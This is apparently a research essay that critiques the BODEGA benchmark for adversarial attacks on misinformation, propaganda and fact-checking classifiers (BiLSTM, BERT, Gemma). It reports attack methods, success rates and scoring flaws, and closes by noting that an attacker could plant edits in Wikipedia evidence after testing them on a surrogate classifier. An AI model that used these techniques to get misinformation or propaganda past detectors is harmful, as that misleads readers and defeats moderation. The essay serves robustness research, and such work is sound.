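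An attack can also use the scoring model directly. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* describes the TextTrojaners team's entry in the shared task, a program that produces several successful versions of a text and keeps the one that BLEURT rates highest. Because BLEURT is imperfect, this selection favours versions that it overrates. On fact checking against the most robust of the three victims, the program achieved a semantic score of 0.84 and the best BODEGA score of any entry, 0.82, although human judges found that only 7% of a sample kept the original meaning. The use of BLEURT to select versions can't be the whole explanation. The team blames deleted words and replacement words that fit the context but not the original meaning. But BLEURT evidently didn't penalise these changes enough.

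### What letter distance adds

Przybyła and colleagues include the character score because some edits replace letters with similar-looking characters, such as writing "call" as "ca||". A reader may not notice the change, and the Levenshtein distance is small. But Levenshtein distance ignores the shapes of letters, so changing "call" to "ca||" counts as two replacements, just like changing it to "cats". In their shared-task overview, they acknowledge that the evaluation doesn't directly measure how a text looks, even though readers may refuse to engage with a message in odd-looking letters.

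The character score also penalises rewording that keeps the message the same. If an author moves "after fire in a Ukrainian power plant" to the front of the headline, the character score falls well below 0.5 because most letters are now in different places. A perfect paraphrase would score badly for the same reason. This penalty is unjustified if the attacker cares only whether readers get the message.

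In BODEGA's published results, the penalty has little effect on the ranking of methods other than SCPN. On all four tasks, the other seven methods have average character scores between 0.87 and 1.00, while their semantic scores range from 0.42 to 0.83 and their confusion scores from 0.19 to 0.90. Their BODEGA scores are therefore nearly the product of the semantic and confusion scores. The penalty would matter more for attacks that use a modern language model to rewrite whole sentences well.

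### Weights and alternative measures

BODEGA applies the same formula to an article of several hundred words and to a one-sentence claim. Przybyła and colleagues accept that an ideal measure would take the kind of text into account, and suggest weighting the factors differently for each genre. Because the factors are multiplied, the weights would be exponents. For example, squaring the semantic score in the table for hyperpartisan news lowers BAE from 0.36 to about 0.22 and the genetic algorithm from 0.38 to about 0.18. The genetic algorithm then falls behind both BAE and DeepWordBug, which scores about 0.20. These are estimates from the published averages, but they show that the ranking in the middle of the table depends on a choice of weights that nobody has tested.

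The shared task's leaderboard also weights every task and victim equally. SINAI came last overall, although it had the best fact-checking score of all six teams against both the BiLSTM and BERT. Its overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how well it attacks classifiers of false claims.

Przybyła and colleagues reply that finding the right weights would take an annotation study, in which people judge which changes are acceptable in each kind of text. They call this a promising direction for future research. Until someone does such a study, equal weights are at least simple and easy to inspect, and there is no evidence that other weights would be better.

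They also tried other models for the semantic score. One was an SBERT cross-encoder, which reads both texts together and estimates their similarity. Another was BERTScore, which matches the words of the two texts by comparing the vectors that a language model assigns to them in context. They chose BLEURT partly because it agrees better with human judgements than BERTScore and other popular measures, but their own experiments gave no decisive evidence that any approach was better. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), a study of attacks on models that generate text, such as translation systems, had already called measuring similarity automatically an open problem. It recommends defining adversarial examples separately from the method of measuring similarity, so that researchers can replace the method without changing what counts as success. BODEGA's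 software is open, so users can in principle replace the semantic component, but scores from different components would not be comparable.

Newer studies also use large language models to make this judgement. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a model rates the similarity of the original and modified sentences from 1 to 10, and the attack aims for a rating above a threshold. Such a model could take into account what makes a particular text non-credible, which BLEURT can't do. But the number of successes still depends on the threshold. A higher one keeps the sentences closer to the original but reduces the number of successes, so the study chooses a threshold that balances the two. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) instead uses human ratings to estimate a "real" success rate. This estimate is more trustworthy, but collecting ratings for every experiment in a benchmark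 as large as BODEGA would be expensive.

Przybyła and colleagues don't rule out returning to the older approach of measuring how much accuracy falls when there is a fixed limit on changes to the text. That would also require an annotation study to find out how much change is acceptable in each task.

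## When has a hyperpartisan article passed as ordinary news?

In BODEGA's hyperpartisan news task, a targeted attack succeeds when the classifier flags an article from a hyperpartisan outlet but labels a modified version of it as ordinary news. The true label describes the outlet, so it is hard to say whether the label still applies to a modified article.

### Where the labels come from

The articles come from SemEval-2019, one of a series of competitions in language processing. To build the dataset, Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (*SemEval-2019 Task 4*, 2019) started from two public lists that sort news publishers by political bias, one by journalists at BuzzFeed News and the other by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The lists disagreed about only nine publishers. The team removed those nine and any publisher with neither a clear focus on politics nor a separate politics section, which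 left 383. They then downloaded 754,000 articles and labelled each one by its publisher. Half the articles come from hyperpartisan publishers, split equally between left and right.

Kiesel and colleagues define hyperpartisan articles as ones that look like regular news but either ignore opposing views or attack them fiercely. They put left-wing and right-wing articles in one class because earlier research found that the two extremes are closer in style to each other than to the mainstream.

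BODEGA trains its victim classifiers on 60,235 articles, a tenth of those available for training, and uses another 400 for the attacks. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, count 202 articles from hyperpartisan outlets and 198 from ordinary ones among the 400. Przybyła and colleagues' example of an ordinary article is an *Albuquerque Journal* report that Syria will miss a deadline for giving up chemical weapons. Their hyperpartisan example, from the website Crooks and Liars, calls Fox "Faux 'news'" and a congressional hearing a witch hunt.

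No publisher appears in both the training and the test data of SemEval-2019. The same is probably true of BODEGA, since its 400 attacked articles and 3,600 reserve articles add up to the 4,000 in SemEval's test set. If so, a victim classifier can do well only by learning habits of writing that many hyperpartisan outlets share, because none of the test outlets were in its training data.

### Outlet labels and article labels

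SemEval-2019 also had a smaller dataset of 1,273 individually labelled articles. Three people rated each article from 1 (no hyperpartisan content) to 5 (extreme). The organisers dropped articles on which the raters disagreed strongly or were unsure, and counted an average rating of 4 or 5 as hyperpartisan. Agreement on the remaining articles was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

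The competing systems did much better on the article labels, where the best accuracy was 0.822, than on the outlet labels, where it was 0.706. Guessing would give 0.5 on either. The winner on article labels came eighth on outlet labels. The winner on outlet labels, which its developer had optimised for those labels, came 27th of 42 on article labels. Part of the gap in accuracy may be because most teams concentrated on the article labels.

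Kiesel and colleagues suspect that labelling by outlet gives the wrong label to the most informative articles: ordinary articles from hyperpartisan outlets and hyperpartisan articles from ordinary outlets. A classifier needs these articles to learn to tell partisanship from certain publishers' house style. The organisers had expected the size of the larger dataset to outweigh this problem. After seeing the results, they recommended focusing on larger datasets in which every article is labelled individually.

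Some later researchers have been cautious about the outlet labels. *Text and author-level political inference using heterogeneous knowledge representations* (2022) uses the two sets of labels for separate tasks, one about the text and one about its author, and treats the media source as the author. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (2025) leaves out the outlet-labelled data because the labels are too noisy.

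BODEGA's labels contain the same noise. Some of its 202 "hyperpartisan" articles are probably plain news reports from partisan websites. If a victim classifier flags such a report and an attack reverses that decision, BODEGA records a success even though no partisan writing has got past the classifier. The victims' F-scores on this task may also understate how well they recognise partisan writing, because some of their "errors" could be correct classifications of mislabelled articles.

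### When the rewriting removes the partisanship

On this task, a modified article always keeps its true label, because the label depends on who published the original. Suppose someone rewrites the Crooks and Liars piece as a sober account of the hearing, removing the insults and quoting both parties. Its formal label is still "non-credible", so the attack counts as a success if the classifier now labels it ordinary news. A language model can produce this kind of rewrite for any article.

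This is arguably a real success. A calm article can be as one-sided as an angry one, and under the SemEval definition, ignoring the other side is enough to make an article hyperpartisan. The outlet still chooses which events to report and which facts to leave out. Any false claims remain after the change of tone, and readers may trust them more when they sound like a news agency report. If the outlet wanted to spread a message, and readers take the same message from the new version, it has achieved its aim.

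The argument against counting a toned-down article as a successful attack is that a text classifier is needed only to judge the writing. A platform that wants to flag everything from certain outlets can check the publisher against a list, which is how the SemEval organisers produced their labels. If the writing is no longer partisan, "ordinary news" is the right label. The outlet also loses the highly emotional content that Kiesel and colleagues say makes fake news spread fast, so a filter that makes partisan outlets write soberly has partly worked.

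The first argument seems stronger if the rewrite has removed only the tone, and the second if it has removed the one-sidedness. Outlet labels can't show which of these the rewrite did, but ratings on the SemEval scale could. People would rate the rewritten article, and the attack would count as successful only if the average was still 4 or 5. With rater agreement as low as 0.5, a study would need several raters per article and many articles.

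The BODEGA score doesn't settle the matter either, because its character score penalises any thorough rewording. A rewrite that kept every insult in different words would score as badly as the sober one. TurQUaz, a team in the 2024 shared task, used the language models Llama 3 and Mistral to paraphrase the texts. Przybyła and colleagues report that none of the team's attempts with language models did better than its program for editing characters. If the team judged its attempts by BODEGA score, the result shows little about whether paraphrases get past classifiers.

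### Why a small edit can leave the message intact

Small edits to a news article mostly avoid this problem, because nearly all of the partisan writing remains. Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 news articles with the highest BODEGA scores from BERT-ATTACK's untargeted attacks on the BiLSTM. In six, the new text meant the same as the original. In 13, the meaning changed only in a few sentences that were not crucial to the article. In one, the meaning changed so much that the original label might no longer apply.

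Przybyła and colleagues give an example of a local change in an article of about 440 words on the Syrian army's capture of Aleppo. BERT-ATTACK changed one word, so that the army reports control of all of "south Aleppo" instead of "east Aleppo". This changes the factual claim, but the headline still says that Aleppo is completely back under government control, the same sentence still calls the city liberated, and a later one describes crowds celebrating the departure of "the last of the terrorists". A reader gets the same story with the same slant. Przybyła and colleagues explain that news articles are typically redundant and keep their sentiment throughout, so a single change doesn't affect the overall message.

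Redundancy explains why the message survives the attack, but not why the classifier's prediction changes. If anything, redundancy should help the classifier, which still has many other signs of partisanship to use after one is removed. Przybyła and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why rumour threads, which consist of many posts, are hard to attack.

One possible reason is that the attacked classifiers rely heavily on individual words. The system that did best on outlet labels in SemEval-2019 used only words and short word sequences, and another reached an accuracy of 0.704 on article labels from single words alone. "East" is not a partisan word, but a classifier trained on outlet labels may have learned that a certain kind of outlet wrote a lot about east Aleppo. In that case, the edit removed a clue to the article's source rather than its slant. This is a guess that can't be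 checked from the published example.

Length also gives an attacker more words to try, and Przybyła and colleagues list long inputs among the risk factors. Lewoniewski and colleagues, who won the shared task as team OpenFact, conclude instead that a high BODEGA score is harder to achieve on longer texts. Their own results for news don't support this, since they scored higher on news than on any other task against each of the three victims.

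The Aleppo article is weak evidence that partisan news can pass as ordinary news. It comes from an untargeted attack on the BiLSTM, the weakest victim, and Przybyła and colleagues don't report the article's label or which way the verdict changed. The wording suggests a hyperpartisan outlet, but the BiLSTM may have classified the original as ordinary news and the edited version as hyperpartisan.

### Results without a limit on queries

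The table, taken from the detailed results of Przybyła and colleagues, shows the percentage of verdicts that two attack methods changed when they could query the victim without limit. The "Caught" columns cover articles from hyperpartisan outlets that the victim had flagged, so they show how often such an article passed as ordinary news.

| Victim | BERT-ATTACK, all articles | BERT-ATTACK, caught | DeepWordBug, all articles | DeepWordBug, caught |
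|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 98% | 96% | 53% | 47% |
| BERT | 96% | 95% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemma 2B | 91% | 95% | 31% | 34% |
| Gemma 7B | 75% | 55% | 18% | 5% |

BERT-ATTACK has the best average BODEGA score of the eight methods on this task, at 0.56. Against three of the four victim classifiers, it made nearly every hyperpartisan article they had detected pass as ordinary news. The fourth, Gemma 7B, still detected almost half of the articles it had caught before the attack, although its F-score is no better than that of the smaller Gemma model.

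The text of the BODEGA paper gives DeepWordBug's average over all articles as 25%. This is probably a slip, because the figures for the four victim classifiers average 33% and 0.25 is the method's BODEGA score. Against Gemma 7B, DeepWordBug got only 5% of the hyperpartisan articles the model had caught to pass as ordinary news. That is about six to ten articles, given the model's F-score and the 202 hyperpartisan articles available.

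The entries in the 2024 shared task did better still. Przybyła and colleagues report these best scores for each victim:

| Victim | Team | Verdicts changed | Semantic | Character | BODEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| BERT | OpenFact | 100% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| RoBERTa | OpenFact | 99% | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

RoBERTa is a language model similar to BERT. The organisers had trained it on successful adversarial examples from BERT-ATTACK to make it resist attacks, though for news they generated these examples from only 6,000 training articles. The training may have helped against BERT-ATTACK, which changed 67% of RoBERTa's classifications compared with 96% of BERT's. It hardly helped against OpenFact's method, which replaces words with near-synonyms and uses TextFooler when that fails.

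These are untargeted results, but OpenFact's 100% success rate against BERT includes practically all the hyperpartisan articles that BERT had caught, at least about 120 of them, judging by BERT's F-score. The results don't show whether the articles were still partisan after the attack, because the shared task's human judges looked only at fact checking.

### How much of the improvement is real?

The best BODEGA score against the BiLSTM rose from 0.64 for BERT-ATTACK to 0.91 for TextTrojaners. BERT-ATTACK had already changed 98% of the classifications while leaving 99% of the characters unchanged, so almost all of the improvement came from the semantic score, which rose from 0.66 to 0.91.

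There is reason to doubt the older semantic scores. DeepWordBug's semantic score is about the same on news (0.78) as on propaganda (0.79), although it changes at most about 0.5% of the characters in news and about 4% in propaganda. Every propaganda text is a single sentence, so the edited sentence is the whole text. If edited sentences in news have about the same share of their characters changed, they make up no more than about an eighth of a typical article. The unedited sentences should score 1, so the article's average should be about 0.97.

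Something other than the edits therefore seems to lower the score, perhaps the way the software splits long texts into sentences and pairs them, or formatting changes that the attack programs make by accident. If this affects the older programs more than the newer ones, part of the rise from 0.64 to 0.91 doesn't come from better attacks. The share of changed verdicts doesn't depend on BLEURT, so this problem doesn't affect the finding that nearly all verdicts can be overturned.

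### The victim reads only the beginning

BODEGA's victim classifiers process only the beginning of a long article, because Przybyła and colleagues set the maximum input length to 512. For the BiLSTM, the limit is in tokens, the words, parts of words and punctuation marks into which a model divides a text. The paper gives BERT's limit in characters but almost certainly means tokens, because 512 characters would cover little more than a headline and a few sentences. The limit probably applies to the Gemma models too, because they were trained with the same procedure. In ordinary English, 512 tokens are roughly 400 words, so the classifiers could process most of the Aleppo article but perhaps not its last few sentences.

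The similarity scores, however, cover the whole article. Suppose an article has 40 sentences of equal length and the victim processes only the first 20. An attack changes five of those sentences and 2% of the characters in the first half, and each changed sentence has a BLEURT score of 0.6. The semantic score is 0.95 and the character score 0.99, for a BODEGA score of 0.94. Calculated over the first half alone, the semantic score would be 0.90, the character score 0.98 and the BODEGA score 0.88. Including the 20 unprocessed sentences therefore raises the BODEGA score by 0.06.

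Including those sentences is right if the question is whether the outlet's message reaches its readers, because people can read them even if the classifier doesn't. But the score then understates how much an attacker had to change in the text that the classifier judged, and the same edits get a higher score in a longer article. This may be part of why news seems easier to attack than single sentences.

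A change beyond the cut-off can't affect the classification, so in a long article every edit that works is in the headline or the opening paragraphs. Readers are most likely to see those parts, yet the semantic score gives a sentence there no more weight than one in the last paragraph.

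## When has a propaganda sentence passed as plain reporting?

In BODEGA's propaganda task, the label describes the wording of a single sentence, not its publisher. A targeted attack succeeds when the victim classifier flags a sentence that uses a propaganda technique but labels the modified version as free of propaganda. The technique may be a single word, though, so a small edit can remove it and make the new label correct.

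### How annotators labelled the sentences

The sentences come from the 2020 round of SemEval, the competition series that also supplied the news articles. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, describe how they collected 536 articles from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check classes as propaganda and 36 that it doesn't. Professional annotators marked the exact words in which an author used one of 14 techniques. Two of them worked through each article separately and then settled doubtful cases with a third person. Their instructions were to mark as little text as possible and to judge the technique, not the message. Three of the techniques are:

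- Loaded language: words with strong emotional implications, as in "how stupid and petty things have become in Washington".
- Name-calling: a label that makes the audience hate, fear or admire someone, such as "Republican congressweasels".
- Flag-waving: an appeal to strong feelings about a nation or another group to justify an action or idea, such as the promise that entering a war will give "us" a better future in "our country".

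None of these techniques requires a false statement. The organisers also left out techniques that annotators could recognise only by consulting other sources. BODEGA's example of flag-waving is a question about what could justify another war after earlier ones "left us bleeding, bankrupt, divided and disillusioned". An attack on a propaganda classifier has to preserve a way of persuading people, rather than the falsehood that an attack in fact checking has to preserve.

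Przybyła and colleagues split the 371 articles with public annotations into sentences and label a sentence 1, or "non-credible", if it overlaps any marked passage. A reporter who quotes propaganda can therefore write a "non-credible" sentence. For instance, one of the organisers' examples of a slogan is a sentence reporting that Trump tweeted "BUILD THE WALL!" A marked passage can also run over several sentences, and each of them is labelled 1 even if it looks innocent on its own. If an attack gets a sentence like these past the classifier, a reader of that sentence would notice little or no propaganda in it.

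The annotators didn't find the task easy either. Their agreement with the final labels averaged about 0.6, where 1 is perfect, even though they had helped settle those labels.

### Edits that remove the technique

One example of the problem is the sentence that refers to "the hysteria of the left" and calls the Trump administration firm on Russia. The table compares two invented edits.

| Edit | Character changes | Character score | "Hysteria" remains |
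|---|---|---|---|
| "see" → "view" | 3 | 0.98 | Yes |
| "hysteria" → "concern" | 6 | 0.95 | No |

If both edits change the verdict, and BLEURT gives the first a semantic score of 0.90 and the second 0.75, their BODEGA scores would be 0.88 and 0.72. BERT-ATTACK's successful examples on this task average about 0.63, so even the second edit would score above average. The character score doesn't distinguish the second edit from the actual attack on this sentence, which also took six character changes to replace "Despite" with "Given".

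But only the first edit is a successful attack, assuming "hysteria" is all that the annotators marked. "The hysteria of the left" ridicules the left's objections, while "the concern of the left" only reports that they exist. The second edit therefore removes the propaganda, and a classifier that passes the sentence is right. The published example has a label only for the whole sentence, so we can't check which words were marked. An annotator might also see exaggeration in the claim that it is "impossible" to see the administration as anything but firm. If so, the sentence would still contain a propaganda technique after the second edit, and the attack would count.

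Da San Martino and colleagues write that propaganda works best when readers don't notice it, so the author may be quite happy with the softer version, as with a toned-down news article. But the task is to detect particular techniques, and an author who drops the technique has complied with the filter.

The problem could affect much of the data. Loaded language is the most common technique, about twice as common as name-calling, and both have some of the shortest marked passages, so replacing a word or two can remove the whole technique. The 371 articles contain 6,128 marked passages, and about 4,800 of BODEGA's sentences are labelled as propaganda, which gives about 1.3 passages per propaganda sentence. Most of these sentences therefore probably have no second technique that would keep the label correct after the first is removed.

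As a classifier gets better at detecting propaganda, an edit that changes its label is more likely to have removed the propaganda. BERT-ATTACK starts by finding the words that most affect the classifier's score. If the classifier has learned to detect loaded language, those will often be the loaded words, and replacing them may remove the propaganda. A perfect classifier would pass an edited propaganda sentence only if the edit had removed the propaganda.

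Some evidence suggests that real detectors respond partly to the techniques. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) tested a propaganda detector on articles by language models. The detector wrongly flagged 80 of 553 non-propaganda articles by Llama 3.1, and these contained an average of 2.6 rhetorical techniques, compared with 2.2 in the others. The gap is small, so the detector's verdict must also depend on other things.

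### How to check whether the technique survived

People would have to annotate the edited sentence again, following the original instructions and without knowing which words had changed. The attack would succeed only if they still found a propaganda technique. They would need to see the surrounding article, because a technique such as repetition may not be recognizable from one sentence.

Annotators would also have to label the unedited sentences, because the original annotators agreed only moderately. Suppose they found a technique in 80% of the original sentences and 60% of the edited ones. The edits would then have removed the technique from about a quarter of the sentences where annotators could recognise one. Without the originals, the loss would look like 40%.

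The positions of the marked passages could reduce this work, because a program could pick out the edits that touch a marked passage and annotators could concentrate on those. Edits elsewhere can still matter, for example if they turn an insult into a criticism of that insult, but that is probably rare. BODEGA drops the positions when it gives each sentence a single yes-or-no label. Later tests on the same data, such as those in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, also use yes-or-no labels.

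It would be cheaper to have a model look for the techniques, but the published accuracy figures are discouraging:

- The best system in the 2020 competition had an F-score of only 0.52 at finding the marked passages.
- *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights persuasion techniques for its users. Its classifier has an F-score of 0.42 when all decisions count equally, and 0.24 when each of the 23 techniques does.
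- *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) tested language models on six techniques, and none beat a baseline built on the older RoBERTa.

In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), most language models did fairly well on loaded language and name-calling, the techniques that a one-word edit removes most easily, but struggled with clichés and the black-and-white fallacy. Claude Sonnet scored 0.89 on loaded language, compared with 0.49 for GPT-3.5. Many of the models tested are now old, so current ones may do better. A model could at least sort the sentences first, with people checking the doubtful cases.

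### How many sentences got through

With no limit on queries, the genetic algorithm has the best average BODEGA score in untargeted attacks on the four victim classifiers, 0.49, but it needs 887 queries per sentence. BERT-ATTACK scores 0.46 with 76 queries. The genetic algorithm changes more of the classifiers' decisions (84% against 72%) but preserves slightly less of the meaning.

BERT-ATTACK has a lower character score on propaganda sentences (0.91) than on news articles (0.97), but it replaces only about two words in an average sentence, compared with roughly twenty in an average article. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* reports average lengths of 24 words for the sentences and 709 for the articles. At six characters per word, including the space, a 9% change to a sentence is about 13 characters, while a 3% change to an article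 is about 130.

Targeted attacks show more directly whether propaganda gets through. The table gives the share of propaganda sentences that the victim classifier flagged correctly before the attack but passed after it.

| Method | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 94% | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 94% | 79% | 85% | 78% |
| DeepWordBug | 72% | 64% | 38% | 29% |

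The genetic algorithm still changes at least as many verdicts as BERT-ATTACK. But BERT-ATTACK preserves the sentences better, so it now has the higher BODEGA score against every victim (0.50 to 0.66, compared with 0.49 to 0.62). The differences between the two attacks are small, and so are the sets of sentences. BERT caught at least about 57 of the roughly 122 propaganda sentences, so the gap of five percentage points against it amounts to three to six sentences.

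DeepWordBug's lower figures may be more trustworthy. It changes letters within words, and a reader who sees "hysteria" with a letter missing still recognises the insult. The sentences it gets past a classifier therefore probably still use the propaganda technique, even when the edit changes the loaded word. This would mean that well over half of the propaganda sentences BERT had caught, and more than a quarter of those Gemma 7B had caught, can pass with their propaganda intact. The word-replacement methods get many more sentences through, but some of those may no longer be propaganda.

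### Was the "homes" sentence propaganda at all?

Przybyła and colleagues illustrate a fully synonymous edit with a sentence about hurricane damage, in which Puerto Rico's housing secretary estimates that about 70,000 homes have been destroyed so far and 250,000 have major damage. BERT-ATTACK replaced the first "homes" with "houses", which changed the BiLSTM's classification.

The edit certainly preserves the sentence's true label, but Przybyła and colleagues don't give that label or the direction of the change. The attack was untargeted, so the change could have gone either way. The sentence attributes its figures to a named official and contains no emotional language. An annotator might, at a stretch, have marked an appeal to authority, but reporters often quote officials for this kind of figure. About 71% of the sentences in the data have the label 0 (no propaganda), and this looks like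 one of them. If so, the edit made the BiLSTM flag plain reporting as propaganda, which shows that the classifier is brittle but doesn't show that propaganda got past it.

Another example is closer to what a propagandist would want. It accuses two people, Fastiggi and Goldstein, of making a problem "even worse in their attempt to explain it away". BERT-ATTACK changed "explain" to "explained", which makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the accusation intact. The label is again missing, but if the annotators marked the sentence as propaganda and the BiLSTM detected it before the change, this is a real success.

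Przybyła and colleagues found that none of the 20 examples with the highest BODEGA scores from this attack had changed enough in meaning to put the label in doubt. They suggest that the classifier relies on features of style. If a word like "homes" can sway the BiLSTM, an attack on it can often succeed without changing the loaded words. These examples don't come from the stronger victims, where an attack is probably more likely to remove the propaganda technique.

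### Euphemisms from language models

Attacks that use language models carry a further risk, because the models tend to tone down what they rephrase. The program in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* prompts a model for rewordings, breaks them into small changes and tests these on the victim classifier. The researchers found that the models often replaced sensitive, toxic or crude wording with euphemisms. They object that such paraphrases don't fit the style of the text and stray too far from the original. A euphemism can also remove the propaganda technique, since a polite substitute for an insult is no longer name-calling.

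The program filters out most of these paraphrases based on the kind and size of the change, not its tone. It rejects changes that only add or delete words, or that affect more than two thirds of a fragment or one third of the whole text. Replacing "hysteria" with "concern" changes one word out of 23, so it would pass.

One published example slightly softens a sentence claiming that the *Guardian* "quickly – and very quietly – rowed back" its certainty about a story. In the new version, the newspaper "revised" its certainty. The researchers consider the meaning unchanged, and the factual claim is the same, but "rowed back" suggests an embarrassed retreat, whereas "revised" is neutral. Most of the insinuation survives only because "very quietly" is still there.

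Language models don't always soften a text, though. For propaganda, the researchers asked for a less formal style, which had given the best BODEGA score of six kinds of instruction in preliminary tests. One edit changed people who "know nothing at all about catholicism" to people who "don't have a clue" about it, which is at least as rude. The researchers had people compare the meaning and naturalness of the edited texts but told them not to assess credibility, so we don't know how many of the propaganda sentences kept their propaganda technique.

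## When has a refuted claim passed as supported?

In BODEGA's fact-checking task, a targeted attack succeeds when the classifier correctly labels a claim as refuted but then labels the modified text as supported. The label describes the relation between the claim and its Wikipedia evidence, so an edit to either can make the new label correct. The attack counts only if the evidence still refutes the claim after the edit.

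### Where the claims come from

The data come from FEVER, a 2018 competition in automated fact checking. Its pairs of claims and evidence are hand-made, and each pair has one of three labels:

- Supported: the evidence justifies the claim.
- Refuted: the evidence shows that the claim is false.
- Not enough information: the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Przybyła and colleagues dropped the third label so that the task would have two possible answers, like the others in BODEGA. They joined all the evidence for a claim into one text and included the titles of the Wikipedia articles, because a sentence from an encyclopaedia often makes little sense without the article's title. Some claims need evidence from more than one article. One such claim is that Cersei Lannister appears in a series by an author from the United States, and its evidence combines an article that lists the novels she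 appears in with another that names their author.

This dataset is the largest of the four, with almost 173,000 training pairs, which may be one reason most of the victim classifiers are so accurate on it.

Without the third label, the classifier must output "supported" or "refuted" even if an edit has made the evidence irrelevant to the claim. Neither label is then correct, and it is unclear whether the attack has succeeded.

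### A true claim that became false

In one pair, the evidence describes the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1986 American comedy-drama, and the claim is "Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1986 film". BERT-ATTACK replaced "1986" in the claim with "1987", and the BiLSTM changed its verdict.

The original claim was true, and the new one is false because its date is wrong. If the BiLSTM labelled the original as supported and the new claim as refuted, it was correct both times and the attack failed. Przybyła and colleagues don't report the two verdicts, so the BiLSTM may instead have rejected the true claim and then accepted the false one. It would then have been wrong both times, but the edit would still break the rule that the true label must stay the same.

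This edit barely lowers the BODEGA score. It changes only one of the roughly 260 characters in the claim and evidence combined, so the character score is above 0.99. Because the evidence is unchanged, even a BLEURT score of 0.6 between the original and edited claims would give a semantic score of 0.80 and a BODEGA score of about 0.80. The example's actual score is not published, but it is among the 20 highest BODEGA scores from roughly 350 successful attacks by BERT-ATTACK on the BiLSTM.

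Przybyła and colleagues examined all 20 by hand. Eight changed only individual characters, such as punctuation marks. Two kept exactly the same meaning, three changed the grammatical form, and two changed the meaning slightly but probably left the label intact. The other five changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply, so a quarter of the highest-scoring attacks on this task were probably failures. Przybyła and colleagues note that many of the edits changed names or numbers, which made the attack pointless.

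This is predictable, because BERT-ATTACK chooses replacements that a language model rates as likely in the context, and "1987" is about as likely in that sentence as "1986". FEVER's claims come from altering sentences in Wikipedia, as Bethany and Chiang (2025) point out in *CAMOUFLAGE*, and this makes the problem worse. Changing a year is an obvious way to turn a true sentence into a false claim, so an attack that changes a year may just produce a new FEVER claim with a different label.

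### Two edits to the claim about David Bowie

The refuted claim "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica" comes with evidence that puts his record sales at 140 million worldwide. The table shows two invented edits to the claim.

| Edit | New claim | Character changes | Character score | Still refuted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "only" → "solely" | David Bowie solely sold records in Jamaica | 3 | 0.98 | Yes |
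| "only" → "also" | David Bowie also sold records in Jamaica | 4 | 0.98 | No |

Suppose the victim labels both new claims as supported, and BLEURT scores them 0.9 and 0.6 against the original claim. With the evidence unchanged, their BODEGA scores would be about 0.93 and 0.78. Both are above the average of about 0.69 for BERT-ATTACK's successes on this task.

Only the first edit is a successful attack. The second, like deleting "only", makes the claim almost certainly true. A strict annotator could choose "not enough information" because the evidence doesn't mention Jamaica. Either way, the evidence doesn't refute the new claim, so the victim classifier hasn't passed a refuted claim as supported.

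To check an attack on this task, a person would have to read the changed claim with the changed evidence and choose from all three FEVER labels. The attack would count only if the person still chose "refuted". Asking whether the meaning has changed is a different test. If an attacker replaces "Jamaica" with "Iceland", the meaning changes but the evidence still refutes the claim, so a classifier that labels it as supported has made an error. However, someone who wanted people to believe the story about Jamaica has gained nothing, because the classifier accepted a different claim.

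### How many refuted claims got through

In untargeted attacks, BERT-ATTACK has the highest average BODEGA score of the eight methods, 0.57, and changed 83% of the verdicts. The genetic algorithm is second, with a score of 0.52 and 77% of verdicts changed. DeepWordBug changed only 31%. The text of the BODEGA paper gives 26% instead, apparently another case where the percentage was confused with the method's BODEGA score.

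The table shows targeted attacks. The percentages are the shares of refuted claims that the victim had caught but then labelled as supported.

| Method | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 85% | 62% | 76% | 80% |
| Genetic | 88% | 63% | 50% | 58% |
| DeepWordBug | 64% | 27% | 8% | 3% |

BERT-ATTACK's BODEGA scores in these attacks range from 0.41 against BERT to 0.59 against the BiLSTM. BERT had correctly labelled at least about 180 of the refuted claims, so BERT-ATTACK made it label more than 110 of them as supported. DeepWordBug made Gemma 7B label only about six refuted claims as supported.

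We don't know how many of these claims were still refuted after the edit, but there is some reason to think this problem affects targeted attacks less than untargeted ones. Because a film has only one correct year, almost any change to the year makes a true claim false, while a false claim usually remains false if its year is changed at random. The same holds for names and places. Edits that alter facts should therefore spoil many attacks on supported claims but fewer attacks on refuted ones. The *Hannah and Her Sisters* example fits this, because the original claim was true.

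Editing a single word can make a refuted claim true, as with "only" in the claim about Bowie. Editing the evidence can also remove the detail that contradicts the claim. If "a 1986 american comedy" becomes "a popular american comedy", the evidence no longer refutes a claim that the film is from 1987, but it doesn't support it either.

The manual check covered attacks in both directions, so its failure rate of a quarter may be too high for refuted claims. But it included only the highest-scoring examples, and lower-scoring ones have probably changed more. Human judges in the 2024 shared task also found far more changes of meaning in fact-checking attacks than the manual check did.

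A small character edit can change a claim's meaning, for example by changing one digit of a year. Even DeepWordBug's edits therefore need checking when they affect numbers.

### Which text may the attacker edit?

BODEGA lets an attack change both the claim and the evidence. Przybyła and colleagues justify this by pointing to the vandalism and hoaxes already found on Wikipedia.

One practical objection is that an edit to Wikipedia has to last until the system retrieves it, and testing several versions of a passage on a real system would take a new edit for each. BERT-ATTACK makes about 150 queries per pair on this task. An attacker could instead test versions on a similar classifier they run themselves and publish only the final edit.

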